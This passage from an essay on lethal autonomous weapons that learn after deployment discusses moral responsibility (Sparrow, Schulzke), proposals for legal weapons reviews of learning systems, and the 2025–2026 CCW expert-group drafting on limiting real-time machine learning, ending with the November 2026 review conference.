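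The ICRC wanted the Convention's Review Conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. But the conference ended in November without agreeing on a specific mandate to negotiate one, as the Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

### Who is to blame for what a weapon has learned?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to learning weapons on moral grounds in *Killer Robots* (2007), long before the expert group first met. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be to blame for a war crime. Since the aircraft has no pilot, Sparrow considers whether the blame falls on the people who programmed it, the officer who sent it or the machine itself.

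Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned that it could choose wrongly, and because they built it to learn from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it would later do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who ordered the mission did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

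Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) contains a strong reply. Armies already divide responsibility among many people. Soldiers make choices within their orders, and their superiors answer for those orders, the training and the limits they set. Schulzke would place autonomous weapons in the same chain of command, so that developers answer for the design and military and civilian leaders answer for how and where they let the weapon operate. They can all be responsible without having foreseen the particular bombing. An officer who releases a weapon over a crowded town, knowing that its behaviour may have changed since its last test, has already done something blameworthy.

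Holding people responsible for what a weapon does works well when someone was careless, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still learned something terrible. A human pilot would share the blame with the superiors, but in Sparrow's case nobody takes on the pilot's share. Armies do tolerate some deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a missile's fin breaks and the missile falls on a house. The real disagreement is whether a learned mistake is more like a broken fin or a pilot's crime, and Sparrow's conclusion depends on it being more like the crime.

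The ICRC insists that humans remain accountable, but it argues that holding anyone to account becomes hard if nobody can explain why a weapon struck a particular person. With a learning weapon, investigators would need to know its state at the moment of the strike, and an expendable drone destroys that evidence on impact unless it has already transmitted a copy. Britain similarly described traceability to the expert group as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, although it preferred that the text refer only to explainability.

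Schulzke's reply does not weaken the ICRC's case for a ban. If an officer is to blame for releasing a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee, then the wrong was releasing it, which is what the ICRC wants states to prohibit.

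## The case for allowing learning within fixed limits

The ICRC's argument does not rule out a learning weapon if someone can show beforehand how far its behaviour could drift. Lawyers who would permit such weapons have tried to work out what showing this would require.

### What learning could add

The military case for learning after deployment is that a weapon could adapt to an enemy's new tactics when its engineers cannot update it. Engineers may need only hours to counter a trick such as putting tyres on tanks, but they cannot send the update to a drone while the enemy is jamming its radio link, or to an underwater vehicle on a patrol of several weeks.

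Learning might also protect civilians. Suppose engineers trained a model on pictures taken in spring. At harvest time, farmers bring out combines, which the model has never seen and mistakes for armoured vehicles. A weapon with a frozen model will repeat the mistake until someone replaces the model, whereas a learning weapon might correct itself. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians better in certain circumstances, although it was referring to technology in general, not to learning.

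How much a weapon could learn in use depends on its feedback. A camera shows whether a shot hit, so a weapon can learn to aim from its own results. To learn that combine harvesters are harmless, it would usually need a person to tell it so, and engineers could then retrain and test the model instead of letting the weapon learn in use. The case for learning in use is therefore fairly strong for aiming and steering, but much weaker for recognising civilians, which is what the humanitarian argument depends on.

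### Aiming better or choosing differently

McFarland and Assaad (2023), who examined how lawyers could review weapons that learn in use, distinguish between optimising behaviour and modifying it. In their example, a weapon whose task is to locate and shoot targets learns in use to shoot slightly ahead of a target moving at a certain speed and distance. They call this optimisation because the weapon gets better at the same task. They accept that it makes the weapon somewhat less predictable, but point out that its purpose is still known and that armies already tolerate some risk of weapons and soldiers behaving unexpectedly.

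A fixed goal isn't enough to make learning safe. The road robot with the drifting threshold keeps its goal of destroying military vehicles, yet it still puts five times as many civilian vehicles at risk. McFarland and Assaad add a legal condition for such cases: learning counts as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of behaviour that the law forbids. The locate-and-shoot weapon must not learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than its reviewers assumed, even if it would then destroy more targets. If learning creates a new kind of danger to civilians or increases an existing one, people have to review the weapon again and decide whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions.

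This condition bases the limit on the weapon's risks rather than its goal, so somebody has to measure those risks. The road robot cannot measure them because it records a destroyed bus as a success.

The lawyer William Boothby proposed a simpler rule in 2018. A weapon may learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but it may not learn to loosen limits that people set to comply with the law. For cases in between, Boothby would have testers establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible outcome complies. Under this rule, the road robot could learn to raise its threshold but not to lower it.

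Boothby's rule is easy to enforce when the weapon adjusts a single number. In a neural network, though, the same weights help recognise many kinds of vehicle, so an update that makes the weapon better at sparing buses could make it worse at sparing ambulances. Whether that update tightens or loosens the limits depends on which vehicles one counts. Enemy soldiers could also exploit the rule by disguising their tanks well enough to teach the weapon to hold its fire. That would be a military problem, not a legal one, but armies might refuse to buy a weapon that can only become more hesitant.

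### Reviewing what a weapon has not yet learned

McFarland and Assaad describe three difficulties for the lawyers who review a learning weapon. The weapon's software will respond to battlefield events that nobody can list in advance. The review must also cover decisions soldiers used to make, such as whether a target is lawful, and no agreed standard exists for a machine that makes them. International judges have asked whether a human attacker had a "reasonable belief", and it is unclear what that would mean for software. Finally, reviewers need to know why the weapon acts as it does, which an opaque model does not reveal.

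McFarland and Assaad report growing support for reviewing the weapon again at intervals after deployment. Governments that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as a new one, and McFarland and Assaad see no obstacle to including modifications that the weapon makes itself. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons from ever reaching the battlefield. If lawyers examine learned behaviour only at the next review, the weapon may already have used it to kill people.

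Their solution is that each review must cover what the weapon does now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next one. Let θₖ be the weapon's state at review k, R(θₖ) the set of states it could reach before the following review, and A the set of states in which its behaviour would be lawful under the intended conditions of use. The condition is then

R(θₖ) ⊆ A

for every review. The learning rule and the calendar of reviews have to fit each other: the faster a weapon can change, the sooner the lawyers must return. If they cannot return in time, the engineers must restrict what it can learn.

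The road robot could meet this condition. Suppose its designers let it record at most five successes between reviews and then lock the threshold. The threshold could then take only six values, from 0.80 down to 0.75, and testers could try all of them. They could even test only the lowest, because lowering the threshold only adds vehicles to those at risk. If the robot would be lawful at 0.75, it could be deployed.

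The same check soon becomes impractical for a system that can adjust more numbers. The original robot's threshold can take 21 values between 0.80 and 0.60. A robot that adjusted ten such numbers independently would have about 17 trillion possible combinations, and there might be no single worst case to test. McFarland and Assaad themselves think a full assessment in advance may be infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained learning systems.

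In practice, reviewers would also need access to weapons in a combat zone, and enough specialists to examine them. Since each weapon learns from its own experience, a thousand drones might need a thousand reviews. Researchers are working on weapons that report their own changes and signal when a review is due, but McFarland and Assaad expect such reports to be only a partial solution.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires the armed forces to test a weapon again if machine learning has changed how it operates, to make sure that its safety features still work. Taken literally, this would require a new test after every update. An army could realistically comply only by collecting updates, testing them together and then releasing them, which is much the same as retraining between missions.

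### Whether anyone can test such a weapon

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, are more pessimistic. They write that systems able to learn in real time, and potentially to alter their own program, "almost certainly" cannot undergo the testing an army must complete before it may field a weapon. They cite McFarland and Assaad, among others, on the difficulties.

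They raise the point in an argument about definitions. They think a definition of autonomous weapons should leave open whether such weapons are acceptable. If it requires learning in use, every autonomous weapon is untestable by definition, which settles that question before anyone can debate it. They also object to definitions that seem designed to exclude anything that exists, such as Britain's former requirement of "understanding higher-level intent".

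Both objections apply to China's 2018 paper, which made "evolution" part of its definition of LAWS. They are weaker against the 2022 version because it lists weapons to ban, and judgements about weapons belong in such a list.

The two sides disagree less about testing than they seem to. Lundgren and Wood are probably right that a weapon that can rewrite its targeting model without limit is untestable, and McFarland and Assaad's condition would also rule it out. But a weapon that learns only how far ahead of a moving target to aim, within a range that testers have already covered, is also learning in real time, and it would be odd to call it untestable. Whoever wants to field a weapon that learns should have to show that its learning is confined in this way, and few systems that learn anything ambitious would meet that requirement.

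The weaker part of McFarland and Assaad's proposal is its reliance on weapons reviews. They note that only a handful of states are known to review their weapons. Ukraine's delegate told the expert group in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. An army that does not review its ordinary weapons is unlikely to have lawyers re-examine each drone at the front.

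Governments also review their own weapons, mostly in secret. Even if Lundgren and Wood are right that states already may not field weapons that cannot be tested, each government would judge its own tests. A shared rule on learning would at least give other states something to hold that government to.

### The limit that states drafted

States drafted such a rule in the December 2025 rolling text of their expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS. The text lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. One is to make sure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are the limits people set for a weapon's task, and elsewhere the list mentions types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The rule is close to McFarland and Assaad's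 line, since it lets a weapon improve how it carries out its task but not redefine the task.

At a consultation in January 2026, some participants were concerned about the word "significantly" and about the language on machine learning more generally, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The concern is understandable, because the word allows a weapon to change its own mission a little without specifying how much is too much. Human Rights Watch (2026) later urged states to keep what it described as an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. That rule would be stricter, since it makes no exception for small changes.

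According to a United Nations transcript, the chair presented a new draft on 3 September and said that it now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The chair was explaining paragraph 37(d), later renumbered 36(d), so "materially" probably replaced "significantly" in the limit on learning.

Britain had asked for the same change in a neighbouring paragraph on reviewing modified weapons, because lawyers who review weapons already use a standard of materiality. Roughly speaking, a modification is material if it could alter the reviewer's conclusion. This is a better test than the size of the modification, because a small update could lead a weapon to attack ambulances, while a large one that improved its steering might not affect the conclusion.

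On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) not to rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, according to that day's United Nations transcript. This is mostly uncontroversial, since a weapon that steers around an obstacle has not changed its mission. But if an officer authorises a very broad mission, such as attacking any vehicle in a province, the same reading could also cover a weapon that learns a great deal while staying within that mission.

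Delegations also disagreed about how binding the measures were. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline that states must not treat as optional, while Canada said they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations, according to a United Nations transcript from earlier that week. Türkiye listed paragraphs phrased with "must", including the one on legal reviews but not paragraph 36, and said the list was incomplete.

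### Testing the rule on the road robot

Whether the drifting threshold breaks this rule depends on what counts as a mission parameter. The robot's orders, to attack military vehicles on one road, never change. If only the orders count, the threshold is just a means of carrying them out, and paragraph 36(d) does not apply. But the threshold also determines which vehicles the robot treats as military. At 0.60 the robot attacks vehicles that it would have let pass at 0.80, so its actual target group has grown even though its orders are the same.

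The second reading is better, because the danger to civilians depends on what the robot treats as a target, not on how its orders describe one. The robot's owner could still argue that a human had authorised every later setting, because the designers approved the formula before deployment. The owner could also argue that each step of 0.01 is immaterial, although 20 of them together are not. The rule works only if states compare the weapon with the version that people last reviewed, rather than the version before the latest update.

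The paragraph on reviewing modified weapons fits the robot better. In the December draft, it covers any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the weapon's anticipated effects. A fivefold increase in the civilian vehicles at risk would surely qualify, whether or not the threshold is a mission parameter. The draft does not limit the paragraph to modifications made by people.

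During the September debate some delegations wanted to delete this paragraph, while Spain, Peru and Ukraine defended it as a safeguard. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested that reviews should ensure "continued" compliance and that states should keep operational logs so they could reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. For a learning weapon, both proposals would matter more than the choice of adjective. States could use the logs to see when the robot's threshold had fallen and after which attacks. The December wording requires a review but does not require the weapon to stop operating in the meantime, so a robot could keep lowering its threshold until the review was complete.

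### A characterization without learning

The group describes the weapons in paragraph 25 of the report without mentioning learning. As the lawyer Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It includes both frozen and learning weapons, as Lundgren and Wood recommend. They still find it far too broad, because it also fits weapons built to destroy objects, which can kill people when debris falls on a town.

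Before the adoption, the chair recorded that paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. The group had considered tests based on design and rejected them. So if a system built to track vehicles learned to attack them on its own, its makers could not exempt it from the rules by citing its original purpose.

However, the paragraph appears to exclude weapons that people send against a specific group of targets, such as a formation that officers have identified. According to a United Nations transcript of the 31 August debate, Ireland called this exclusion a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of the targets degrades the longer a system operates. Learning would make it degrade faster. A self-updating drone sent after one tank column might fall outside the characterization, and therefore outside the limit on changing its own mission, even though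 it could come to mistake other vehicles for that column.

The chair also removed the September draft's paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring or stockpiling weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected the matter to come up again in later negotiations. Without that paragraph, the text restricts the use of learning weapons far more clearly than their production.

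### The November review conference

France reminded the other delegations that the September 2026 report is not a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating one and called on the Convention's Review Conference in November to start.

The conference did not agree to negotiate legally binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal status remains open. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the consensus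 rule, a single state could still weaken the limit on learning or keep it from becoming law. Türkiye had already declared in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.
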